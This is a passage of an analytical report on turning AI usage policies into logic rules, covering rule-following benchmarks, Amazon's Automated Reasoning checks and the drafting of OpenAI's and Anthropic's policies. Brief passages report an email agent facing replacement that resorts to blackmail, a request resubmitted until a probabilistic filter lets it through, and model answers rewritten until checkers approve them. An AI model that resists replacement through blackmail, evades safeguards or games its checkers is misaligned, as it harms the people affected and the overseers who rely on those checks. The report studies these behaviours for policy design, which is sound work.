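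Newer models have replaced all of these. *RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, nearly all of them newer, on 240 different tasks. In each task, an agent has to find the relevant rules in real documents and the facts in a folder of files. GPT-6.1-Sol had the highest average score, at 55.3%. It scored 85.9% on tax but only about 26% on procurement and on PostgreSQL, a database system. Tax calculations are therefore much less of an obstacle than the DeonticBench scores suggest, although the two sets of tasks aren't directly comparable.

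Yuan and colleagues then replaced the documents with a structured, human-checked map of how the relevant rules depend on and override each other. GPT-6.1-Sol improved by five points overall but by less than one on tax, while GPT-5.5 improved by seven points overall and 14 on tax. Some of this gain must come from not having to find the rules. But the best model scored only 60.4% even when given the right rules, so applying them to scattered facts is hard in itself.

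On simpler decisions, a current model may need little help applying a policy written in prose. *DelegationBench* (2026) tests whether an agent acts when permitted and refrains otherwise. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 97.6% with the policy in prose and 100% with a structured version.

Structure seems to help most with exceptions. In *RuleWeaver* (2026), models working with 200 rules, mostly with their reasoning modes off, did consistently badly on questions that depend on exceptions. In *From Statute to Control Flow* (2026), models received a tree of a statute's rules and exceptions. The overall gains were mixed, and the tree was most informative when an exception decided the case.

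### Encoding the policy once

Nair, Lipka and Daly at IBM tested an arrangement closer to what a company would use. In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (2026), they describe three steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.7 translates the policy once into an answer set program, along with a list of the facts the program needs.
2. For each question, a smaller model fills in those facts without seeing the policy.
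3. A solver applies the rules and returns the answer.

They tested this on four tasks. Three came from RuleArena, an existing benchmark: airline fees, income tax, and whether basketball trades break the NBA's salary rules. The fourth, from a collection of moderation examples called PolyGuard, was to decide whether a workplace situation complies with a human resources policy. They also reworded every question in six ways, for example by adding distractions or an angry tone. The table shows the share of correct answers from the open model GPT-OSS-120B when it had the policy in its prompt and when it found facts for the solver.

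| | Prompt | Prompt, reworded questions | Logic | Logic, reworded questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline fees | 38% | 27% | 100% | 98% |
| Income tax | 7% | 0% | 31% | 29% |
| NBA trades | 25% | 22% | 48% | 46% |
| Workplace policy | 95% | 94% | 96% | 93% |

Even an 8-billion-parameter model reached 61% on airline fees with the solver, compared with 1% without it. The method also used a tenth as many tokens per airline question, because the model didn't have to reread the policy.

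These comparisons probably make logic look better than it is. With the policy in the prompt, the models' answers averaged 63 tokens on airline fees and 28 on tax, which leaves little room for step-by-step reasoning. A current reasoning model would do much better.

The tax results suggest that a faulty encoding can limit accuracy whatever the model's size. All four models that Nair and colleagues tested, from the smallest to the largest, scored 31%. If finding the facts were the main obstacle, the smallest model should have done worse, so the limit was probably the program they all shared. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that some of their encodings have gaps.

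The benchmark has errors too. Xiao and Cai (2026) found in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* that RuleArena's own tax program omits an instruction to replace a negative amount with zero. Restoring that instruction changes 27 of the 300 answers, which could move a tax score by at most nine percentage points.

The solver also found that in 94 of the 300 airline cases, the encoded rules allowed two or three different outcomes, because the fee can depend on which bag counts as the free one. A single answer from a model would hide this. Nair and colleagues told the program to choose the cheapest outcome. A real airline might choose differently, but its staff could at least see that the rules allowed more than one.

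Using logic did not consistently change the results on the workplace policy, and it took about twice as many tokens. A typical rule in that policy is "Do not work under the influence of drugs or alcohol." Once a model has decided whether someone was under the influence, the solver has almost nothing left to work out. Many clauses in a usage policy also depend mainly on one such judgment, such as whether a user means to harass someone. Logic is more useful for the insurance waiver, where several plain facts interact through an exception.

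### Repeatable verdicts

A solver always gives the same verdict for the same facts, whereas a language model may not. Inconsistent verdicts are unfair to users and can be exploited. If a check blocks a forbidden request 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who submits the request ten times has a 65% chance of getting it through at least once.

The order of the rules can also matter. *LPG* (2026) reports that reordering the list of policies changed the accuracy of DynaGuard, a fast model that reads policies, by up to 7.4 percentage points. The order of DDL rules has no effect, because the superiority relation defines every priority.

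Most systems still need a model to decide whether the atoms are true, so the solver can't remove all the instability. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) measures how much remains. Its method turns a policy into a Python program that sends narrow questions to a small model and combines the answers. For example, one policy requires escalating a support conversation when the customer has raised the same unresolved request at least three times. A model can judge whether a message repeats an earlier request, and ordinary code can do the counting.

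Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the programs and revised them against new examples designed to expose differences from the policy. Mazza and Levi then ran each system five times on the task of identifying which parts of a financial dashboard a user's message refers to. The programs changed their answer at least once on 5% to 7% of the examples, depending on the small model. GPT-5.5, given the whole task, changed its answer on 37% of the examples, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 26%.

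Some of that stability may come from switching off the small models' reasoning, which Mazza and Levi did partly for this purpose. The programs were also more accurate on the dashboard task, but GPT-5.5 and Gemini were more accurate at auditing fitness advice. A stable program can also repeat the same mistake every time, and an attacker who finds the mistake can exploit it until somebody corrects the rule.

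### Reasons an auditor can check

A model can also explain its verdict, and its explanation is often easier to read than a proof, but it may be faulty even when the verdict is right. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2026) make this point about models' written reasoning in *VERICOT*, and describe a method that checks each step by translating it into logic. A program's trace, by contrast, lists the rules that actually produced the verdict.

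That makes a mistake possible to find, but somebody still has to look. Xiao and Cai give an example from DeonticBench's reference programs. Alice supports her father Bob, and the tax rules allow an exemption of $2,000 for the taxpayer and $2,000 for each dependent:

```
correct     Alice $2,000  +  Bob $2,000   =  $4,000
program     Bob   $2,000  +  Bob $2,000   =  $4,000
```

The program counts Bob twice, because it can prove he is a dependent in two ways, and leaves out Alice. The mistakes cancel out, so the program passes the benchmark's test, which compares only final answers. The same rules would give the wrong total for a taxpayer with no dependents. Anyone who read the trace could see the problem.

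A company that wants reliable reasons therefore has to test them separately from the verdicts. For the insurance rules, a test could pass if the program permits a full payment without review because of WAIVER, and fail if the program reaches that result because REVIEW is missing.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

The most prominent commercial product of this kind is Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, generally available since August 2025. It checks a chatbot's answers about a policy, such as whether a passenger can get a refund. An, Bayless and colleagues explain how it works in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*.

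A language model first translates the policy into logical rules, which the customer can inspect, test and correct. When the chatbot gives an answer, three models separately translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion. A solver checks whether the translations agree. If they do, it checks whether the conclusion follows from the premises and the rules.

An and colleagues illustrate this with a park that charges $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and tax adds 10%. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough, and the chatbot says no. The obvious calculation supports it:

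```
(37.50 × 0.60 + 10) × 1.10  =  35.75
```

But visitors can also buy credits at 60 cents each and spend them as dollars. Using credits limits the discount to 25%, which raises the price to $38.125. The senior can pay $15 of this with credits that cost $9, and the remaining $23.125 in cash:

```
(9 + 23.125) × 1.10  =  35.34
```

So the senior can get in. The solver found both possibilities and reported that the chatbot's answer did not follow from the policy. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted the answer.

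An and colleagues ran a larger test with questions about British government guidance and similar documents, and nobody corrected the translated rules. They ran 563 examples three times each, which gave 1,131 decisions on correct answers and 558 on faulty ones. The table compares Amazon's system with language models that read the documents directly.

| | Correct answers approved | Faulty answers approved | Share of approvals that were wrong |
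|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's checks, three translations must agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6% |
| Amazon's checks, one translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% |
| Three model judges must agree | 366 | 30 | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 7.3% |

An and colleagues emphasise soundness, which they define as the share of all decisions that are not wrongful approvals. Amazon's checks score 99.4% and the three judges 98.2%, but a system that approved nothing would score 100%. Amazon's checks approved only 14.9% of the correct answers, and when they approved an answer, they were only slightly more likely to be right than the judges were. AWS promises "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses in its announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), but the system classified 42.4% of the answers correctly in this test.

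An and colleagues defend the trade-off because a company can revise an unapproved answer or pass it to an employee, whereas a wrong promise to a customer does immediate harm. Their best evidence is a test in which a model rewrote each rejected answer up to ten times, using the checker's feedback. For 14 questions that the documents could not answer, Amazon's checks eventually approved one answer, the panel of three judges approved nine, and three other model-based checkers approved all 14. Logic seems most useful in cases like this, where a system keeps trying until it gets approval.

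The system takes 5 to 15 seconds per answer, which is slow for a live chat. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* also advises customers to avoid policies that depend on free-form text or require the translation step to interpret a value, so the system suits refund rules much better than a ban on needless cruelty.

### Finding contradictions in advance

An and colleagues also tried the system on Ryanair's refund policy, which begins with a general rule and lists exceptions later. The automatic translation turned both into strict rules:

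```
flight_operated, did_not_travel → ¬refund
denied_boarding → refund
```

Both rules apply to a passenger who was denied boarding on a flight that operated. Together they imply that no such passenger can exist. Without a specific case they don't contradict each other, so a program that checked only whether the rules could all be true would find nothing wrong. The problem appeared when someone tested a question about such a passenger and the system reported that the facts were impossible.

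In DDL, an encoder would make both rules defeasible and rank the second above the first. A model reading the policy would probably treat denied boarding as an exception without being told to, which is an advantage of policy-as-prompt. But it might also resolve a real conflict without reporting it, and nobody would learn that the policy needed fixing.

Correcting the Ryanair rules took several hours of human work. On 62 test questions and statements, approvals of correct answers rose from 11 to 20 out of 44, and wrongful approvals fell from two to none. About a third of the tests were new to the people making the corrections. They also found an ambiguity about whether a passenger can claim a refund after taking a flight that left five hours late, which only the airline could settle. In June 2026, Amazon added tools that revise rules automatically when tests fail or translations are often ambiguous,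 according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026).

Other tools look for such faults before deployment. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that turns an agent's instructions into rules in Cedar, an access-control language. A program rejects contradictory rules and rules that can never have an effect. A language model compares the rest with the original text.

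*Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) handles rules that have several plausible translations. For example, a model might translate "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated" as requiring any valid credential or as requiring certificates from both sides. A solver orders the translations from strict to loose. The method starts with a strict translation and moves to a looser one only if a language model confirms that the newly allowed requests still satisfy the original sentence. The method expresses any undecided cases as a separate formula, such as "the request has a valid key but no certificate", which a person can rule on.

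In 20 cases that experts judged, this method never produced a rule too loose to enforce, while taking the most common translation did so in five. On another 152 statements, Acar and Goldweber found at least three rules that were too loose, so the method still depends on the language model's judgment at each step.

A developer can use these tools even if a model that reads the policy makes the final decision. The developer could encode the policy once, find clauses that conflict or have no effect, and rewrite them in plain English. For a company with a fairly short policy, this may be the best reason to formalise it.

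### Training on the text

Developers can also train a model on a written specification, as Anthropic and OpenAI do with their documents on model behaviour. *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026) had the open model Qwen 3.6-27B write its own practice dilemmas from a specification adapted largely from Claude's constitution, then trained it on its best answers. In a test where an email agent about to be replaced can resort to blackmail or worse, its rate of misconduct fell from 79.1% to 3.8%. On a test of harmful tasks involving tools, its harm score fell only from 22.6 to 14.8, so training made misuse less likely but did not prevent it. A trained model also gives no separate verdict that a user could appeal, and it can't apply the terms a particular customer has negotiated unless someone supplies them.

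Zhang and colleagues found that a version of the specification with detailed subrules worked about as well as one that explained the values behind each principle, and that both worked better than one with only the principles' titles. A policy made up of bare phrases such as "real money gambling" would therefore probably be poor training text, although it is among the easiest to encode in logic.

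## A current policy tested clause by clause

Bare phrases are easy to write as rules, but a program also has to apply them. The list headed "Protect people" in OpenAI's current policy has twelve entries, most of them bare phrases. Each can be put to four tests:

- Are the terms decidable? "Yes" means that careful readers who knew all the facts would nearly always agree. "Partly" means that they would agree only on a core of clear cases. "No" means that the main term depends on the law of a place the clause doesn't name.
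- Can the checker see the facts? The checker is a program that the developer runs, with access to the conversation, the tool results and the developer's own records.
- Does the text state its exceptions and priorities? A clause passes if it does, or if it can plausibly stand without any. It fails if, read literally, it forbids something the developer seems to allow, or if it leaves open which of two rules applies.
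- Can a program block the act? "Yes" means that the forbidden thing is itself an output, a tool call or the use of an account. "Partly" means that the model only contributes to something that happens elsewhere.

"Deployer" means that only the company that built the product could see the fact or block the act. One of OpenAI's entries contains two rules, so it has two rows. The last four rows are requirements from Anthropic's policy, for contrast. The classifications are this report's own, and a reader could reasonably dispute several of them.

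| Clause | Terms decidable | Facts visible | Exceptions stated | Act can be blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI forbids:** | | | | |
| Threats, intimidation, harassment, defamation | partly | partly | yes | yes |
| Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating | partly | partly | yes | yes |
| Sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content | partly | no | yes | yes |
| Terrorism, violence | partly | partly | no | partly |
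| Developing, procuring or using weapons | partly | partly | no | partly |
| Illicit activities, goods, services | no | partly | no | partly |
| Destroying or breaching another's system or property | partly | no | no | partly |
| Real money gambling | partly | partly | yes | partly |
| Tools that give licensed advice without a professional | no | deployer | yes | deployer |
| A chatbot's claim to hold professional credentials | yes | yes | yes | yes |
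| Unsolicited safety testing | partly | partly | no | no |
| Circumventing safeguards | partly | partly | no | partly |
| National security, police or intelligence use without approval | partly | partly | yes | yes |
| **Anthropic requires or forbids:** | | | | |
| Disclosure of AI at the start of a chat | yes | deployer | yes | deployer |
| Human review of high-risk recommendations | partly | deployer | yes | deployer |
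| Equipment limits independent of the model | yes | deployer | yes | deployer |
| Needless cruelty toward models | partly | yes | no | yes |

Only one of OpenAI's rules passes every test. It forbids claiming or implying that a chatbot has a credential, such as being a licensed therapist. If a chatbot writes "as a licensed therapist, I recommend", the forbidden words are in the output and a program can block them. A chatbot named Dr Nowak is a borderline case, because the name might imply a credential. A company that makes the same claim in an advertisement also breaks the rule, but OpenAI's program would never receive the advertisement.

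Anthropic's rules on disclosure and equipment limits can be checked if the deployer runs the check. Both cover something a program or an engineer can observe, and both bind the company that controls it. The deployer's software can print a fixed sentence before the first reply, which takes no judgment. An engineer can test a speed limit by sending the robot arm a command that exceeds it.

### Doubtful entries

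"Real money gambling" is rated only "partly" because the phrase has no verb, though it looks like the most definite one on OpenAI's list. It clearly covers an agent that places a bet, but not a student who asks why casinos make money. It is less clear whether the phrase covers a poker player who wants advice on a hand, or a casino whose chatbot answers questions about parking. Naming the forbidden acts, such as placing bets and running a service that accepts them, would settle most of these cases.

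The entry on sexual violence is grammatically ambiguous because "content" may belong to both halves of "sexual violence or non-consensual intimate content" or only to the second. If it belongs to both, a novelist can't write a scene of assault. If it belongs only to the second, the clause forbids help with real assaults and doesn't mention fiction.

Whether something is "illicit" depends on whose law applies. A licensed cannabis grower might ask for an advertisement aimed at buyers across a border, where the drug is illegal. OpenAI doesn't specify which law applies. Anthropic's corresponding clause refers to the user's jurisdiction, so an encoder at least knows which law to check.

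Read literally, OpenAI's ban on breaching another's system covers a penetration tester hired by the owner. OpenAI runs a programme for such testers, so it evidently doesn't intend this. If "breach" already implies a lack of permission, the clause needs no exception. But the encoder would then have to include that condition in the definition of "breach", and the checker would still have no information about whether the owner gave permission.

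The weapons ban has no exception either, and it explicitly covers conventional weapons. Yet OpenAI requires approved national security customers to preserve human judgment over decisions about "the use of force", which suggests that some approved uses come close to what the ban prohibits. Whether an approval lifts the ban would depend on the customer's written terms, and the same uncertainty applies to the ban on violence.

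OpenAI's policy bans unsolicited safety testing and, in a separate entry, circumventing safeguards. A tester whom OpenAI has invited doesn't break the first ban but probably breaks the second, since many tests are meant to get round safeguards. The word "unsolicited" gives the tester only a weak permission, which the second ban removes. Anthropic avoids this conflict by forbidding jailbreaks "without prior authorization".

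A university group that measures how often a model refuses harmful requests, without asking OpenAI first, has a different problem:

```
EVALUATE     model_evaluation ⇒P proceed
UNINVITED    safety_test, ¬invited ⇒O ¬proceed
```

EVALUATE comes from the section on training other models, which permits evaluation and benchmarking "within these boundaries". If the phrase refers to the boundaries of the whole policy, UNINVITED prevails. If it refers only to those of that section, neither rule has priority over the other, and a gate that stops only forbidden acts would let the study proceed. OpenAI could resolve the ambiguity by adding a sentence that specifies which boundaries it means.

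Blocking doesn't work well against either kind of testing. A refusal test sends a request and records whether the model refuses, so blocking the request gives the tester a result, and only closing the account would stop the test. A check that recognises a circumvention attempt in time prevents it, so the completed violations are the ones the check missed. The clause would be easier to apply if it named attempts, as OpenAI's clause on intellectual property does.

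OpenAI makes case-by-case exceptions for partners but doesn't list which restrictions these exceptions can lift. This doesn't count against any clause in the table, because a program can look up each approval.

Anthropic's ban on cruelty is a doubtful case because much of the explanation is outside the policy. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) quotes the company's announcement, which limits the rule to repeated cruelty "with no discernible purpose". The announcement also exempts ordinary frustration, pushback, dark creative themes, and model testing and research. The clause would meet the test for exceptions with these additions, but the policy contains none of them.

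The announcement also changes which fact matters. "Needless" seems to depend on whether the user had a reason, whereas "no discernible purpose" depends on whether an observer can see one, which the conversation often shows. The two tests give different results for a researcher who insults Claude for hours without explaining why, because the research exemption covers the study but an observer would see no purpose.

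The means of enforcement has a clearer priority. Goa recounts that when Anthropic let Claude end conversations in 2025, it made this a last resort, after refusals and attempts to redirect the user. Claude is also not supposed to end a chat if the user seems at risk of harming themselves or others. An encoder could write this as a permission to end the chat and a ban that overrides it when someone is at risk.

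For equipment limits, it is unclear what counts as "independent". A fixed mechanical stop is independent of Claude's output, but a limit that Claude can raise through a tool call is not. The case is harder if Claude wrote the controller's software last year and an engineer approved it. The limit then doesn't depend on anything Claude outputs while the machine runs, which is probably what the clause requires, though a strict reader could disagree.

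### What drafting can change

Short additions would fix most of the six "no" entries under exceptions in OpenAI's rows. "Without the owner's authorisation" would help with computer systems, and "without our authorisation" with safeguards. Neither phrase would let a program determine whether an owner agreed. A drafter can make such facts checkable only by requiring someone to produce evidence. For example, a policy could require a security firm to keep each client's written consent and supply it on request. This would make checking easier but add work for honest users.

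Anthropic has redrafted its rules on high-risk uses several times. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) banned automated decisions about credit, employment and housing. The June 2024 version allowed them with human review and disclosure. ConductAtlas' *High-Risk Use Case Operator Safeguard Requirements* preserves the wording that applied from September 2025. The table compares the June 2024 and September 2025 versions with the current one.

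| | June 2024 | September 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers review | advice or subjective decisions that directly affect people, in seven broad fields | much the same | a recommendation in one of 11 listed areas |
| Who reviews | a qualified professional in the field | the same | someone with relevant training or experience, and a licence if the law requires one |
| What the reviewer does | reviews | reviews | reviews "meaningfully", with authority to change the recommendation |
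| Whom the company must tell | customers or end users | people to whom it presents the output directly | anyone who receives the advice or is the subject of the decision |

The lists of acts help an encoder most. In 2024 the employment category covered "integrations related to decisions about the employability of individuals", résumé screening and hiring tools, which left it unclear whether a job advertisement or a shift roster was included. The current text lists screening, ranking, hiring, promotion, setting shifts and other acts, and excludes business operations that don't concern a specific individual. It therefore covers the roster but not the advertisement, and an encoder can represent each listed act as an atom.

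The rule on disclosure also improved. Suppose an employer rejects an applicant on Claude's recommendation, and the applicant never sees Claude's output. The 2024 text leaves unclear whether the applicant is a customer or end user. Under the 2025 text, the employer apparently owed no disclosure, because it didn't present the output to the applicant. The current text clearly requires disclosure. Yet Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Claudes neue Usage Policy* that, according to Anthropic, the duties stay the same and only their scope is clearer. An encoder would still have to change the rule's condition, and a test case about this applicant would show the difference.

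The current policy also improves on the 2024 text by deleting a sentence that made human review "strongly encouraged but not mandatory" for other kinds of content. Deontic logic as used here has no operator for encouragement, so an encoder would have had to leave that sentence out.

Some additions created new undefined terms. The most obvious is "meaningfully", although without it, a glance might have counted as a review under the older rule. The exclusion for fixed formulas applies only if the model "exercises no judgment about the individual". For example, a lender might approve anyone whose income is three times the monthly payment, and Claude might read the income from a payslip that includes an irregular bonus. The formula is fixed, but deciding whether the bonus counts as income may require judgment. The policy also excludes work that is related to a high-risk recommendation without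 providing one, and calls its examples "non-exhaustive". Although the list of areas is closed, the list of exclusions is therefore open, so a program can't conclude that a duty applies just because no listed exclusion does.

Exceptions can also introduce ambiguity. The 2024 ban on rating people's trustworthiness had no conditions. Anthropic later added "without notification or their consent", which is fairer to lenders but harder to encode, because it is unclear whether notification or consent alone is enough to permit the rating.

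A rule that is clear to a logician may be unclear to users. The June 2024 text forbade all official law enforcement applications except back-office work, such as accounting, and the analysis of data to find missing persons. A general ban with a few permissions that override it is close to ideal for DDL, but Anthropic rewrote this clause in 2025 because its exceptions were sometimes hard to follow. The current text includes a list of forbidden decisions, such as whom to arrest or charge, which is easy to encode. It also forbids law enforcement applications that impair people's liberty or rights, a ban that is not easy to encode.

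The default also changed, from forbidden to allowed. In 2024, a police force needed an exception to translate a road safety leaflet for the public, but now it may do so unless a rule bans it. Anthropic said that its 2025 rewrite did not change what was allowed. That may be true of how it enforced the rule, but the 2024 and 2026 texts differ on uses that neither mentions.

OpenAI's latest revision also has mixed effects. An archived copy from ConductAtlas (2026) shows that in July 2026 the policy forbade automating high-stakes "decisions" without human review. The November text forbids automating high-stakes "actions", including transactions and submissions. A gate can check these more easily, because an agent usually performs them through tool calls. But the clause now also covers "other steps that materially affect" a person's interests. The revision also opens the list of areas by introducing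 it with "such as", in the same season that Anthropic closed its own list.

### Keeping the rules up to date

OpenAI's changelog has fourteen entries, nine from 2021 and 2022 and five from the four years since. Some of the later changes were large, though. In 2023 OpenAI merged its rules on use cases and content into one policy, and in October 2025 it adopted a single set of policies for all its products. A reorganisation like this can break the link between every rule and its source clause, even where the rules stay the same.

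Anthropic revises its policy about once a year. According to *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026), the November version is the fifth, and its PDF has 17 pages. If those pages are of ordinary length, encoding them by hand, with as many pages of tests, would take about 80 hours, or two working weeks, at the average rate in the Italian experiment. Anthropic gave users 35 days' notice of the new text, and OpenAI gave 30. One person could therefore rebuild the whole rule set before a revision took effect, although settling disputes about meaning could take longer.

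Usually a maintainer would not need to start again. A revision could go through four steps:

1. Find the changed sentences and the rules linked to them.
2. Write new rules, and give the old ones an end date instead of deleting them.
3. Run every test case on both versions and list the verdicts that differ.
4. Ask the drafters whether they intended each difference.

An agent might submit a student's visa application without anyone checking it. OpenAI's old wording might not have banned this, because submitting a form is arguably not a "decision". The new wording does ban it, because the submission affects someone's rights in the area of migration. The third step would list this case, and OpenAI could confirm that it meant the ban to cover it.

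The old rules have to stay available because a user may appeal a suspension that predates the change. But dates don't settle every case. If someone abused Claude daily until 11 November and once more on the 12th, the policy doesn't specify whether the earlier abuse counts toward "sustained".

Comparing texts alone is a poor guide to how much work a revision needs. ConductAtlas automatically compared copies of OpenAI's policy from June and July 2026 and marked two of 34 sentences as modified, but the only change was from straight to curly apostrophes. Rijo, however, points out that Anthropic used to act if it "learn[ed]" of a violation and now acts if it "suspect[s]" one. That change lowers the standard of proof for every clause, so a program no longer has to establish a violation before Anthropic may suspend the account. Anthropic also added warnings and limits as possible responses, which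 suits a check whose flags are mostly false alarms.

Rules can also go out of date while the policy stays the same, because the policy depends on other documents. Anthropic's text relies on a list of supported regions, separate guidelines for products that serve minors, and a policy for software in its directories. OpenAI's refers to the company's principles for national security partnerships. A maintainer has to watch all of these and any contract that changes the rules for a particular customer.

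### What a developer could publish beside the prose

Much of this work would be easier if developers published a few things with the policy, starting with an identifier for each clause. OpenAI numbers none of its prohibitions, and Anthropic numbers only its high-risk areas and physical actions, though it does number the rules in its directory policy for MCP servers, programs that connect a model to outside tools and data. Developers should keep a clause's identifier the same when the order changes and never assign it to another clause. A suspension notice could then cite the exact clause, and the user could appeal on that point.

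Definitions, priorities and decided cases could be attached to the same identifier. For OpenAI's ban on circumventing safeguards, an entry might look like this:

```
id            people-11
text          circumventing our safeguards
definition    safeguard = a refusal, a filter or an account limit
yields to     a written invitation or approval from OpenAI

cases
  an invited tester tries a known jailbreak           permitted
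  a user disguises a request to get past a filter     forbidden
  a user asks a clearer question after a refusal      permitted
  a tester claims an invitation, but none is on file  forbidden
```

The definition and verdicts here are invented, and OpenAI would have to supply its own. The entry resolves the conflict over invited testers and specifies what happens when a fact is missing. A clause that works better as a standard than as an exact rule can keep its vague wording and rely mainly on the cases.

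A developer could publish cases that show where permitted work ends and keep private those that would teach someone how to cause harm. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026) describes a partial precedent, in which OpenAI wrote policies as prompts for other developers to use, on subjects such as graphic violence and dangerous challenges. OpenAI calls these policies a starting point, and they don't reveal the full extent of its internal policies.

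Users would also need to know whether they could rely on the cases. In 2025 Anthropic published examples of forbidden uses of agents in a help article, and said that the article does not replace or supersede its policy. If published cases had the same status, a security tester could follow one exactly and still lose their account because a reviewer read the policy's prose differently. A developer could prevent this by promising not to penalise anyone for conduct that a published case permits, unless it had already withdrawn the case and announced the change.
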